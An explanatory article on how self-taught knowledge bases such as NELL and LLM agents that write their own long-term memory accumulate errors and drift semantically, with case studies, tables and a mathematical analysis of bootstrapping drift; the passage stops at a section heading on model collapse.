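# Error accumulation and semantic drift in agents that write their own long-term memory

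## How a system comes to learn from its own notes

Some AI systems keep a lasting record of what they have concluded and consult it in later work. This record, or memory store, may be a database of facts or a folder of short text files. A belief is any statement in it that the system treats as true, whether or not it is. Because the same system writes and reads the record, if it writes down something false, it will later find the falsehood among its established beliefs and may draw new conclusions from it.

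In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers built programs that extracted facts from web pages and used each batch to find the next. Since about 2023, developers have built a similar loop into LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of text-generating network behind ChatGPT) plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. These agents store claims about their users, their tasks and the world.

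### Bootstrapping

The older programs relied on bootstrapping, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and then repeatedly trains on its own confident outputs. In a lecture, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (2010) gave the example of a program that compiles a list of cities from a large collection of web text, starting with four names: Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino. The program finds that "mayor of" often comes just before these names, so it searches for other names that follow the phrase and finds San Francisco and Austin. It adds these to the list, uses the longer list to find more phrases, and uses those phrases to find more cities, without anyone having to label more examples.

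The failure in Mitchell's example comes from an equally reasonable phrase, "live in", which the program picks up because people live in cities. But people also live in denial, so "denial" enters the list. In the next round the program finds "traits such as" near "denial" and uses that phrase to collect "anxiety" and "selfish". Four cities and a pile of text leave too many ways to continue the list, and Mitchell described the task on the slide as "underconstrained".

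A proposed entry such as "Austin" or "denial" is called a candidate until the program accepts it, and accepting it is called admission. Precision is the share of accepted beliefs that are correct. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) estimated that their self-taught knowledge base, NELL, had a precision of 74% after 67 days, when it held more than 242,000 beliefs.

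### The memory of an LLM agent

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. When it answers, it can use only what those weights encode and the text in its current prompt, which has a maximum length. Developers therefore put the memory store outside the model and add a routine that saves text to the store and loads it into the prompt.

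Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has moved from Leeds to Bristol. During the conversation or afterward, a model instructed to extract information worth keeping reads the transcript and writes a candidate entry, "The user lives in Bristol." The system searches the store for related entries and finds "The user lives in Leeds." The model can then add the new entry beside the old one, edit the old one, delete it, or leave the store unchanged. Weeks later, the user asks for a dentist. The system searches the store for entries relevant to her request and places the best matches in the prompt before her question. The model recommends a dentist in Bristol because of the information added to its prompt, with no change to its weights.

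An agent can extract statements from conversations or from other records. One that repairs software, for example, can use its own commands, error messages and test results. The raw record of one interaction or task attempt is called an episode.

*Data Management for Agentic Memory*, a tutorial by Li, Tian and Zhou from a database research perspective, reduces the routine to three operations. *M* is the store, and *x* is the latest episode, including the conversation and the agent's trace of its own steps.

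- **Write:** Δ = W(*M*, *x*), and the store becomes *M* ⊕ Δ. The extraction step W works out a set of changes, and ⊕ applies them.
- **Manage:** *M* becomes *g*(*M*). A maintenance step *g* merges, summarises or removes entries, on its own schedule.
- **Read:** *R* = ℛ(*M*, *q*). A query *q*, derived from the current conversation and task, selects some entries for the prompt.

The first two lines both use the current store to produce the next one. The episode *x* also depends on the store, because it contains what the agent said and did after reading *R*. An old belief can therefore shape a new one either by being present when the model updates the store, or by influencing the behaviour that the model later records.

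LLM agents share the city-finding program's cycle of writing, reading, acting and writing again. The program stores "denial" as a city, uses it as an example when searching for more cities, and then stores "anxiety". An agent stores "The user lives in Leeds", reads it back as a fact, books a dentist there, and then writes an entry about the user's usual Leeds dentist. The program uses its entries as training examples, whereas the agent uses them as premises. The agent has one advantage, because a language model has enough background knowledge of English to recognize that denial is not a city. But it has no such knowledge of where a particular user lives.

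In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using documents it does not alter, so a bad lookup spoils one answer and the next question starts from the same documents. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, contrast this with stores that agents rewrite, where they call errors "cumulative and persistent". Their argument from the structure of the loop explains why errors can build up, but it does not give a rate.

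### Who writes, and what

Designs differ in which part of the system writes the notes. In MemGPT, now developed as Letta, the model edits its own notes. Lam and colleagues compare its prompt to a computer's working memory and its store to the disk, with text moving between them as the task requires. Mem0 uses a separate extraction step. As Li and colleagues describe it, that step combines a running summary of the conversation with the last few messages and asks a model for the facts that stand out. They also cite a later Mem0 method that handles updates more cautiously, appending each new fact as its own record and leaving existing records unchanged. This preserves the evidence, but the store may then hold both Leeds and Bristol, and the system has to work out which is current.

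Other designs store conclusions that no one stated. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a small community of characters, stored each character's observations along with "reflections", broader conclusions that the model drew from several observations. A reflection is an abstraction, meaning a rule, summary or lesson that a model infers from one or more episodes. MemoryBank builds abstractions from other abstractions, first summarizing each day's conversations and then combining the daily summaries into a general portrait of the user. Many systems also periodically have a model merge and rewrite stored material into abstractions. This step, called consolidation, can itself damage the material.

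Agents can store lessons about how to perform tasks. Reflexion has the model explain why an attempt failed and keeps the explanation for the next try. Agent Workflow Memory condenses records of past tasks into reusable procedures. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs, revises them in response to runtime errors, and stores the ones that pass verification as skills. Each program therefore has to pass a test outside the model's own judgement, because it must work in the game before Voyager stores it. An agent can't run an equivalent test on a note such as "The user prefers quiet restaurants."

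Coding assistants use both instructions written by people and notes they write themselves. Claude Code, for example, reads instruction files and keeps notes on patterns, corrections and preferences, according to *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation's survey of design patterns. The survey warns that if a system stores both kinds of text without clearly distinguishing them, the agent's inferences can gain more authority than they should have.

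### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

All three of these assistants now write to memory without waiting for a request. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved items only during a conversation and mostly on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and curates memories from them. *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, announced a new memory system built on that process. According to the help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current version continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, and users who have the option can switch back to the older list of separate items. Depending on plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

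Claude has gone the other way, from a summary to separate entries. Its older memory summarized a user's chats every 24 hours, and some Enterprise customers still had that version in late August 2026. For everyone else, Claude saves memories by topic during the conversation, on its own initiative or on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a project deadline moves to September and the next conversation starts from the new date, though the user never asked Claude to store it. Chat also shares its memory with Cowork, where Claude carries out longer office tasks, provided the task runs in the cloud. Claude can therefore use a remark from a chat when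 it prepares a budget in Cowork, and bring details from that task into later chats.

Gemini refers to a user's past chats and generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalised insights". The notice lists these insights and chat summaries as content that Gemini generates, separate from information the user provides. In February 2026, Google began extending personalisation from past chats to free users worldwide. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) noted that it works even when users don't mention the earlier conversation. In November, Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026) described a page that sorts the stored details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also found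 it working on a free account elsewhere. ChatGPT and Claude also let people inspect and correct at least part of what they store.

### Four ways for a belief to be wrong

People tend to use "memory error" for several different things, the simplest of which is a single extraction error. AAIF gives the example of a user who chooses Python for one prototype, which does not establish a lasting preference. A system that stores "The user prefers Python" has misread one episode. The mistake may cause trouble every time the system retrieves it, but it is still one wrong belief.

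Error accumulation occurs when an agent's wrong beliefs help produce new ones, so that their number or share grows. Suppose the agent reads its false note "The user prefers Python" and writes the next three tools in Python. The user accepts them because they work. The agent then reviews its recent projects and stores a second false belief, "The user's team has standardised on Python", which it would not have formed without the first. Unrelated misreadings also add wrong beliefs, but they don't count as accumulation because none of them helped cause another.

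Semantic drift occurs when a stored concept or statement moves away from its original meaning over repeated updates. The term comes from the bootstrapping literature, where Murphy and Curran's *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* used it for extracted terms whose meaning quickly moves away from that of the starting examples. Drift can begin without a mistake. A program collecting women's first names can correctly add Rose and Iris, and then start adding other flowers because they appear in the same phrases as those two words. In an LLM agent, it is more often the wording of a single entry that drifts. Two small rewrites might turn "skips coffee before afternoon flights" into "avoids coffee when travelling" and then into "does not drink coffee", which is false.

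A belief can also become stale, meaning that it was true when written but has since become false, even though its text hasn't changed. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells ChatGPT that they are in Singapore and want dinner. After the trip, the user asks for takeaway that is still open, and a model with a stale memory suggests 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. No check at admission could have caught this, because the statement was correct at the time. The system needs to revise the entry later, and OpenAI's newer process is meant to turn "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

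Researchers can't tell from a fall in precision alone whether accumulation, drift or staleness caused it. If a system misreads one episode in twenty and nothing else goes wrong, its precision stays near 95% however large the store grows. Accumulation can lower that figure as the store grows, drift can lower it as the system rewrites entries, and staleness lowers it even if the system writes nothing. To show accumulation, a researcher has to trace new errors back to old ones, or run the same system with the old errors removed and see whether the new ones still appear.

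### Memory is not retraining

Researchers study a different loop under the name model collapse, in which developers train a language model on text that language models produced. Training changes the weights, so an error learned that way can affect every user of the model, and no one can remove it by deleting a sentence. In the memory loop, the weights don't change. A false belief is text, usually in one person's store, and it has a direct effect only when the system retrieves it into a prompt. Even when developers train a model to manage memory, as Memory-R1 does with reinforcement learning, the model learns when to add, update or delete entries, and the entries stay outside the weights.

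The old bootstrapping programs fall somewhere in between. They trained on their own output, but they learned a collection of phrases and extraction rules, which was far smaller than a language model and much easier to inspect.

The memory loop can feed into model training. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A mistaken note about one user could then become training material for a later model. But training is a separate process with its own setting, and the memory loop runs the same way when that setting is off.

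## What happened to NELL, a knowledge base that taught itself

In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that ran continuously. Each day it was meant to extract more facts from web pages and to get better at extracting them by training on the facts it already had. Carlson and colleagues, who described the first version, were counting on repetition. Web pages state many facts repeatedly in different words, so a program that misses a fact in one sentence has plenty of other chances to find it.

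### The loop

The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as city and emotion, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 correct examples of each. NELL had to find the rest, using 2 billion sentences from a collection of 500 million web pages and its own searches of the live web.

Four extractors looked for candidates, and each used the existing beliefs in a different way:

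- The phrase extractor used the same method as the city-finding program, with phrases such as "mayor of".
- The list extractor put several known members into a web search, then mined the lists and tables on the resulting pages for more.
- The spelling extractor learned from the capitals, word endings and other features of known members. A name whose last word is "peak", for example, scored well as a mountain.
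- The rule extractor looked for regularities among the beliefs themselves. It learned that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball, with a probability of 0.95, and used rules like this to infer facts that NELL hadn't read anywhere.

Another component, the integrator, added the candidates with the strongest support to the knowledge base, provided they didn't conflict with existing entries about related categories. This step was called promotion. The extractors then retrained on the enlarged knowledge base, and the next iteration began. People did little except spend a few minutes approving or rejecting the proposed rules.

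The 2010 version of NELL never removed a belief once it was added. If "denial" got into the list of cities, then for as long as the program ran, NELL could use it as a source of new phrases, a search term and an example of what a city's name looks like.

### The first 67 days

In a 67-day run reported by Carlson and colleagues, NELL completed 66 iterations and added 242,453 beliefs to its knowledge base. About 95% of these placed something in a category, and the rest related one thing to another. The researchers divided the run into three periods, randomly sampled 100 of the beliefs added in each, and judged whether they were correct.

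| Iterations | Beliefs admitted | Precision of new beliefs | Precision of the whole store by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 81% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 74% |

The last column follows from the other two, because NELL kept everything it admitted. The final figure is the average of the three estimates, weighted by the number of beliefs in each period:

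(0.90 × 88,502 + 0.71 × 77,835 + 0.57 × 76,116) / 242,453 ≈ 0.74

On these estimates, the knowledge base ended up with about 64,000 false beliefs, half of them added in the last third of the run. More than four in ten of its newest beliefs were wrong, so the overall figure of 74% overstates how reliably NELL was learning by then.

With a sample of 100, the 57% estimate has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction. The fall from 90% to 57% is much too large to be explained by sampling error, but the fall from 71% to 57% is only just larger than sampling error could produce.

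Outdated facts did not contribute to the decline, because the judges counted a fact as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. They did this because NELL had no way to represent time.

The decline was also very uneven. Carlson and colleagues picked seven categories and seven relations at random and judged up to 25 beliefs from each period. These are five of the fourteen, with the number of beliefs admitted in brackets:

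| Category or relation | Iterations 1–22 | Iterations 23–44 | Iterations 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record label | 100% (1,384) | 100% (890) | 100% (748) |
| City | 92% (4,311) | 80% (3,362) | 96% (1,002) |
| Trophy won by a team | 88% (119) | 72% (104) | 44% (174) |
| Type of product | 28% (35) | 44% (156) | 20% (195) |
| Card game | 40% (584) | 20% (552) | 0% (2,472) |

In half of the fourteen categories, more than 90% of entries were correct in all three periods. Card games had many errors from the start, because the web is full of casino spam and NELL added strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". By the last period, none of the 25 sampled card games was correct. NELL was also adding them more than four times as fast as before, while it added fewer and fewer cities and record labels.

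That growth greatly affects overall precision. When the seven sampled categories are weighted by the number of beliefs NELL admitted to each, their combined precision falls from 92% to 81% to 58%, close to the decline in the whole store. Without card games, it falls from 95% to 86% and then rises to 94%. In this sample, most of the drop in precision by the end came from card games, which kept growing as the good categories ran out of new members. Seven categories out of 123 are too few to show that the whole store declined this way.

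### From cookies to files

Some of the false beliefs were isolated misreadings. For instance, NELL classified "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group, and nothing suggests that an earlier mistake caused this. Its best-known error, however, developed in steps, each leading to the next.

The error, as Carlson and colleagues traced it, began with a true belief that cookies are baked goods. The phrase extractor found that "cookies" often appears before "are enabled in", a phrase from instructions for web browsers. It treated the phrase as a sign of baked goods and used it to find "persistent cookies", which are small files that a website leaves on a computer. The spelling extractor also gave "persistent cookies" a high score because it ends in "cookies". With support from both extractors, NELL accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

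A *New York Times* article excerpted in Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010) describes how the error spread. NELL had classed "Internet cookies" as a baked good and had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies." When it then read "I deleted my files," it concluded that files were probably baked goods too. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell told the newspaper. He corrected the entry for Internet cookies and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods.

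"Files" and "cookies" share only the verb in front of them, and NELL would not have used that verb as evidence without its false belief about Internet cookies. This is error accumulation, and it is also semantic drift because the category moved from food toward computing.

During NELL's first six months, accuracy on about a quarter of the categories and relations fell well behind the rest, and in June 2010 the researchers began correcting obvious errors every two weeks. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a profile of the project, attributes the corrections to problems like the one with cookies. That October, *Aiming to learn as we do, a machine teaches itself* (Ascione, 2010) reported a total of 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87%. The corrections may have contributed to that accuracy, but it could also reflect a different way of measuring.

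Such errors continued despite human corrections. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes another in the category of positions on a sports team. NELL had correctly learned "quarterback" and "first base", but it also came to treat phrases ending in "layer" as sports positions, so it admitted "defence layer" and "cloud layer". Some of these phrases do name positions, but most don't. Each wrong entry gave the spelling extractor another example of a "position" ending in "layer", and NELL had no easy way to detect that the rule was bad.

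### Harder facts or inherited mistakes

Carlson and colleagues gave two explanations for the fall in precision. The first is that NELL found the easiest facts early, so it needed more accurate extractors later just to keep precision steady. The second is that it trained on its own errors, which led it to make more.

Only some of NELL's errors resulted from earlier ones. Mitchell and colleagues found that NELL learned common words for emotions first, such as "gladness" and "loneliness", and was later left with words like "cavilingness". There are only a few planets, but NELL kept looking for more and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". A program could make errors like these even if everything in its store were true. But "files" and "cloud layer" depended on something NELL had wrongly learned before.

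The 67-day run doesn't show how much of the drop in precision came from harder facts and how much from inherited mistakes, because both would make later beliefs less accurate. To measure each effect, the researchers would have needed a second run in which they deleted the false beliefs after iteration 22 and let NELL continue. A drop to 57% in that run would have meant that harder facts caused the decline, and the closer precision stayed to 90%, the more of the decline inherited mistakes would have explained.

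A biomedical version of NELL came closer to that experiment. In *Bootstrapping Biomedical Ontologies for Scientific Text using NELL*, Movshovitz-Attias and Cohen (2012) ran the system on 200,000 research articles, with categories and starting examples drawn automatically from existing scientific vocabularies. One category was fruit-fly genes, which have names such as "white", "arm" and "dad" that usually mean something else. A program that looks for phrases surrounding "white" mostly learns how people write about colours.

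With 50 random gene names as starting examples, NELL's usual method drifted within five iterations. By the seventh, it had 130 terms, 72% of them in the standard dictionary of fly genes. After 50 iterations, it had 651 terms, 29% of them in the dictionary. About 18% of the 521 terms added after the seventh iteration were in the dictionary.

Movshovitz-Attias and Cohen then changed which terms the program learned from. After each iteration, their version calculated what share of each new term's occurrences on the web were in documents mentioning the category. A term used only as the name of a fly gene scores high. "White" scores close to zero, because nearly all the pages that use the word have nothing to do with flies. Low-scoring terms stayed in the store as facts, but the program no longer used them to find new ones.

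Starting from the same 50 random names and reading the same articles, this version finished with 338 terms and a precision of 73%. It found 248 real genes, while the usual method found 186. Because this more careful learner found dozens more genes in the same articles, the usual method can't simply have run out of easy ones. Much of its loss must therefore have come from the terms it was learning from.

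The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the scores came from a large collection of web pages that the usual method didn't use. The new version therefore had extra information as well as a safer way of learning. The gain also varied by subject. In a comparison where the new version also had better starting examples, precision rose from 15% to 66% for chemical compounds, but only from 40% to 52% for drugs and from 37% to 43% for diseases. Still, this is better evidence than anything in the original run that bad examples cause later errors, and it also shows that a true belief can still be a bad example to learn from.

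### The 2014 evaluation

By November 2014, NELL had completed 886 iterations and stored about 89 million beliefs, about 2 million of them with high confidence. It had gained more kinds of extractor, including one that used images, and it could delete old beliefs as well as add new ones.

To test whether learning had made NELL a better reader, Mitchell and colleagues took the contents of its knowledge base at ten points between iterations 166 and 886 and trained a separate version of NELL on each. Every version then read the same material, the original 500 million pages plus the web as it stood in November 2014, and ranked its most confident new predictions for 31 categories and relations. The researchers excluded predictions on which people had already given NELL feedback and judged about 11,000 of the rest by hand.

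For each version, the researchers calculated the precision of the top ten predictions in each category or relation, 310 predictions in all. Precision rose gradually to 85% for the latest version, except that the version from iteration 166 did better than those from iterations 261 to 731. The researchers thought this was probably because people had given NELL an unusually large number of corrections just before iteration 166.

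The fall to 57% in the 2010 study and the 85% in the 2014 study measure different things, so the second figure doesn't show a recovery. The 2010 study sampled from everything NELL had admitted in a given period, including beliefs that had only just qualified. The 2014 study looked at the predictions to which NELL assigned the highest confidence, and those can become more accurate while errors accumulate in the rest of the knowledge base.

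The two studies also gave different weight to bad categories. In 2010, a sampled entry was more than three times as likely to come from the 2,472 card games added in the last period as from the 748 record labels. The 2014 method would have taken ten predictions from each category if it had covered both, so a large category full of errors would affect its overall figure much less.

The 2010 study tested the beliefs NELL had stored, while the 2014 study tested what NELL could extract from a fixed body of text. Mitchell and colleagues didn't estimate the precision of the 89 million stored beliefs, or of the 2 million that NELL held with high confidence. Their result is good evidence that NELL learned to read better over the years, but it doesn't show that its stored beliefs became more accurate.

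NELL's lower-ranked predictions improved but remained much less accurate than its highest-ranked ones. *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report to the project's military funders, reports that NELL's mean average precision rose from 0.30 to 0.55. This score covers the top 1,000 predictions for each of the same number of categories and relations. It is higher when correct predictions rank above incorrect ones, up to a maximum of 1.

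Accuracy also continued to vary widely by subject. In the 2014 evaluation, more than 95% of the top 1,000 predictions were correct for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half were correct for capital cities and for machine learning authors. Many of the supposed machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields. NELL had no category for those fields, so it had few examples of similar researchers who didn't belong in the machine learning category.

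### Consistency and correctness

NELL could get better at reading and still fail to detect that "cloud layer" was a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues traced this to a limit on any system that learns without supervision, which "can at best detect only that it is internally consistent". When a new belief agrees with what the system reads, the system cannot distinguish a correct belief from a misreading that happens to fit.

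NELL's phrase extractor and spelling extractor both classed "persistent cookies" as a baked good, so its evidence was consistent. But both extractors had learned from the same entry, "cookies", and neither had any information about what a persistent cookie is. NELL's design pushed it to become more consistent over time, but Mitchell and colleagues considered it an open question when that would also make it more correct.

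There is a partial answer. Mitchell, in *Never Ending Language Learning*, a set of slides from around 2017, presented a method that he had developed with Platanios and Blum for working out error rates without any labelled examples. Suppose that two classifiers, *i* and *j*, each decide whether a phrase names a city. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

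*a*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ + 2*e*ᵢⱼ

where *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ are their error rates and *e*ᵢⱼ is the chance that both are wrong about the same phrase. If their errors are independent, *e*ᵢⱼ is just *e*ᵢ × *e*ⱼ. Three classifiers then give three equations with three unknown error rates. If the first agrees with the second on 74% of phrases and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, the error rates must be 10%, 20% and 30%, as long as every classifier does better than chance. Nobody has to check a single phrase.

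The calculation fails when classifiers share their mistakes. If three classifiers are always wrong about the same phrases, they agree 100% of the time, and their calculated error rates are zero. NELL's extractors all trained on the same knowledge base, so one false belief could cause several of them to make the same mistake.

Mitchell and the other researchers therefore developed a version that treats independent errors as more likely but doesn't require them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it could estimate NELL's error rates to within a few percent. An error rate can help researchers find a weak extractor, but it doesn't show which beliefs are false. In 2017, when NELL had been running for seven years, the group was still planning to build the method into it.

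### The end of the run

NELL was still running when Carnegie Mellon wrote its 2017 report. By then it had about 120 million beliefs, nearly 4 million of them with high confidence.

The university doesn't seem to have announced when NELL stopped. The last discussions with staff replies on the project's public mailing list, *NELL* on Google Groups, date from August 2018. In February 2019 one user asked whether there was an outage, and in March another wrote that the NELL server had been unavailable for some time, but neither message shows a reply. The learning program may have stopped before the website did, so NELL most likely ended between the autumn of 2018 and the spring of 2019.

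## The mathematics of compounding error

NELL started with correct examples of baked goods and correctly added cookies, but the category still drifted toward computer files. *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) explains how correct examples can lead to this kind of drift. The paper simplifies Espresso, an existing bootstrapping program, enough to analyse it with matrix algebra. It then proves that if the simplified version runs for long enough, it ranks its candidates in the same order whatever examples it starts from.

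Espresso, which Pantel and Pennacchiotti introduced in 2006, uses the same loop as the city-finding program. In its terms, the words it might collect are instances, the phrases around them are patterns, and the starting examples are seeds. Espresso scores each pattern by the instances it appears with, then each instance by its patterns, and repeats. It normally keeps only the highest-scoring patterns and instances from each round, and it has to stop before the results get too noisy. Komachi and colleagues removed both safeguards, so every pattern and instance keeps its score and the program runs until the scores stop changing.

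### Bread, cookies and JavaScript

Suppose a program is collecting baked goods from a text with four instances and three patterns. In this constructed example, 1 means that the pattern and the instance occur together:

| Pattern | bread | cookies | JavaScript | plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly baked X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X are enabled in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| disable X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"JavaScript" matches the second pattern because of sentences like "Check that cookies and JavaScript are enabled in your browser." The table is the instance-pattern matrix, *M*. Espresso fills it with a measure of how much more often each pair occurs together than chance would predict, but this table uses ones and zeros to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

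Each round has two steps. A pattern's score is the sum of the scores of the instances it matches, or **p** = *M***i**. An instance's new score is the sum of the scores of its patterns, or **i** = *M*ᵀ**p**, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns swapped. With bread as the only seed, the scores are:

| Round | bread | cookies | JavaScript | plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
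| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 22 | 16 | 16 |

By round three, the only seed ranks last. Everything in the table is still true, since cookies are baked goods and people do disable cookies. The real algorithm also rescales the scores after each round to keep them from growing, but this doesn't change their order.

Bread falls behind because it shares one pattern with only one other word, while cookies, JavaScript and plugins all share two patterns with one another. The two steps of each round combine into one matrix, *A* = *M*ᵀ*M*, whose entries count the patterns that each pair of instances shares. After *n* rounds the scores are *A*ⁿ**i**₀, where **i**₀ is the starting row of the table. Each score counts the chains of *n* links that lead from the seed to that instance through shared patterns. After three rounds starting from bread, 16 chains lead to JavaScript and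 only 6 lead back to bread.

An eigenvector of *A* is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when multiplied by *A*, because every score changes by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The principal eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. Any set of starting scores is a mixture of eigenvectors. In this example, each round multiplies the principal part of the mixture by about 6.45 and every other part by at most 1.55. The seed's influence therefore shrinks about fourfold per round relative to the principal part, and the scores approach the proportions 0.45 : 2.45 : 2 : 2. Starting from plugins instead gives 2, 14, 12 and 12 after two rounds, which is already the same ranking, and leads to the same final proportions.

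The proof requires that chains of shared patterns connect all the instances. Here only "cookies" connects bread to the software terms, so without that word JavaScript would never receive a score.

Komachi and colleagues recognised this calculation as HITS, Jon Kleinberg's 1999 algorithm for ranking web pages. HITS gives each page a hub score, which is high if it links to good authorities, and an authority score, which is high if good hubs link to it. Simplified Espresso does the same with patterns as hubs and instances as authorities. Its semantic drift is the same effect as "topic drift", a problem already known in HITS, where pages on the dominant topic rank highly whatever the user searched for.

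Drift therefore has a predictable direction. *HITS-based Seed Selection and Stop List Construction for Bootstrapping* (Kiso, Shimbo and colleagues, 2011) used HITS to predict, before running Espresso, which instances it would drift toward. Instances that belong to the target category make good seeds, and the others can go on a stop list of terms that the program must not accept. Across nine ambiguous nouns, mean average precision was 74.2% with seeds chosen this way and 68.4% with random seeds. Stop lists helped much less, raising it from 23.2% to 24.3% in a harder test on less common meanings.

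### Keeping weight on the seeds

Komachi and colleagues tried two remedies from research on web links. The von Neumann kernel adds up the scores from all rounds but gives later rounds less weight:

*A***i**₀ + *βA*²**i**₀ + *β*²*A*³**i**₀ + …

The diffusion factor, *β*, controls how quickly the weights fall, and it must be less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the bread example that limit is about 0.155. With *β* = 0.05, the scores for bread, cookies, JavaScript and plugins are 1.12, 1.28, 0.16 and 0.16, so the software terms score far lower than the food terms. With *β* = 0.15, the scores are 4, 16, 12 and 12, and bread is last again.

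The regularised Laplacian is less sensitive to this setting. It multiplies the seed scores by (*I* + *βL*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, *L* = *D* − *A*, and *D* is the diagonal matrix of *A*'s row sums. Subtracting *A* from *D* penalises instances that share patterns with many others, which limits how much score spreads through a word like "cookies". With *β* = 1, the four scores are about 0.59, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.12. As *β* grows, the scores become more equal, but bread stays first.

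*Graph-Theoretic Approaches to Minimally-Supervised Natural Language Learning* (Komachi, 2010) relates these methods to label propagation, which adds a fixed share of the original seed scores back in every round, whereas Simplified Espresso uses the seeds only at the start.

To test the remedies, Komachi and colleagues used a standard set of 394 sentences containing the word "bank" in ten different meanings. They took each test sentence as the only seed, had the program rank the others, and chose the meaning of "bank" by a vote among the highest-ranked labelled sentences. They then repeated the test on all the nouns in the collection.

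| Method | "Bank", commonest meaning | "Bank", other meanings | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Espresso | 100% | 0% | 44.1% |
| Espresso, run until scores settle | 100% | 30.2% | 46.9% |
| Espresso, stopped after round 7 | 94.4% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Regularised Laplacian | 92.1% | 62.8% | 67.1% |

After nine rounds, simplified Espresso gave the most common meaning, the bank of a river, for every sentence. Full Espresso kept only the best candidates, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it. It did about as well as the two remedies when the researchers stopped it after round seven, but they found that stopping point by checking against known answers, which a program collecting new facts doesn't have.

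Always guessing the most common meaning would have scored 54.5% on all nouns, ten points better than simplified Espresso. Komachi and colleagues suggest that simplified Espresso scored lower because, given how Espresso weights its matrix, the principal eigenvector doesn't always represent the most common meaning. Drift therefore leads to the instances with the strongest connections, which may not be the most frequent.

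### Fresh and inherited error

The HITS result explains which way a ranking drifts, but not how many beliefs will be wrong. A simple recursion can illustrate how errors add up, though it isn't fitted to any real system:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *b* + *r* *e*ₜ

Here *e*ₜ is the share of beliefs added in round *t* that are wrong. Fresh error, *b*, is the share that would be wrong even if everything the system had learned before were true. *r* is how much of the old error the system passes on. If every round adds the same number of beliefs, *r* is the average number of false beliefs that each false belief causes in the next round.

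When *r* is below 1, the error levels off at *b*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 1 or more, it grows until everything new is wrong. With *b* = 0.05 and no errors at the start:

| *r* | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 9.7% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 20% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
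| 1.2 | 5% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All five systems have the same error rate after one round, so a short test of extraction accuracy can't distinguish them. At *r* = 0.9, only 5 of the final 50 percentage points are fresh error. Halving the extraction error would halve the plateau to 25%, but so would reducing *r* from 0.9 to 0.8.

NELL's error rate rose from 10% to 29% to 43% over three periods, but these figures can't show whether it would have levelled off. Fitting the recursion to them gives *r* = 0.74 and *b* = 0.22, which implies an eventual error rate of 82%. But NELL started from correct examples, so *b* should equal the first period's error rate, which was 10%. The recursion also assumes that *b* is constant, whereas NELL's remaining facts got harder and its mix of categories changed. Even without these problems, the margin of error on the last figure alone would allow *r*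 to be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3, and the recursion levels off only if *r* is below 1.

*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent memory, derives a similar formula for a store with a fixed number of slots that the agent overwrites. If, at each step, a good slot goes bad with probability at most *γ* and a bad one recovers with probability at least *λ*, the share of bad slots settles at no more than *γ*/(*γ* + *λ*). When the probabilities equal those limits, the share follows the recursion above with *b* = *γ* and *r* = 1 − *γ* − *λ*. If 5% of good slots go bad at each step, the plateau is 10% when 45% of bad slots recover and 50% when only 5% do. In this version, a high *r* means that errors last a long time, even if they cause no new ones.

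### Lessons from model collapse

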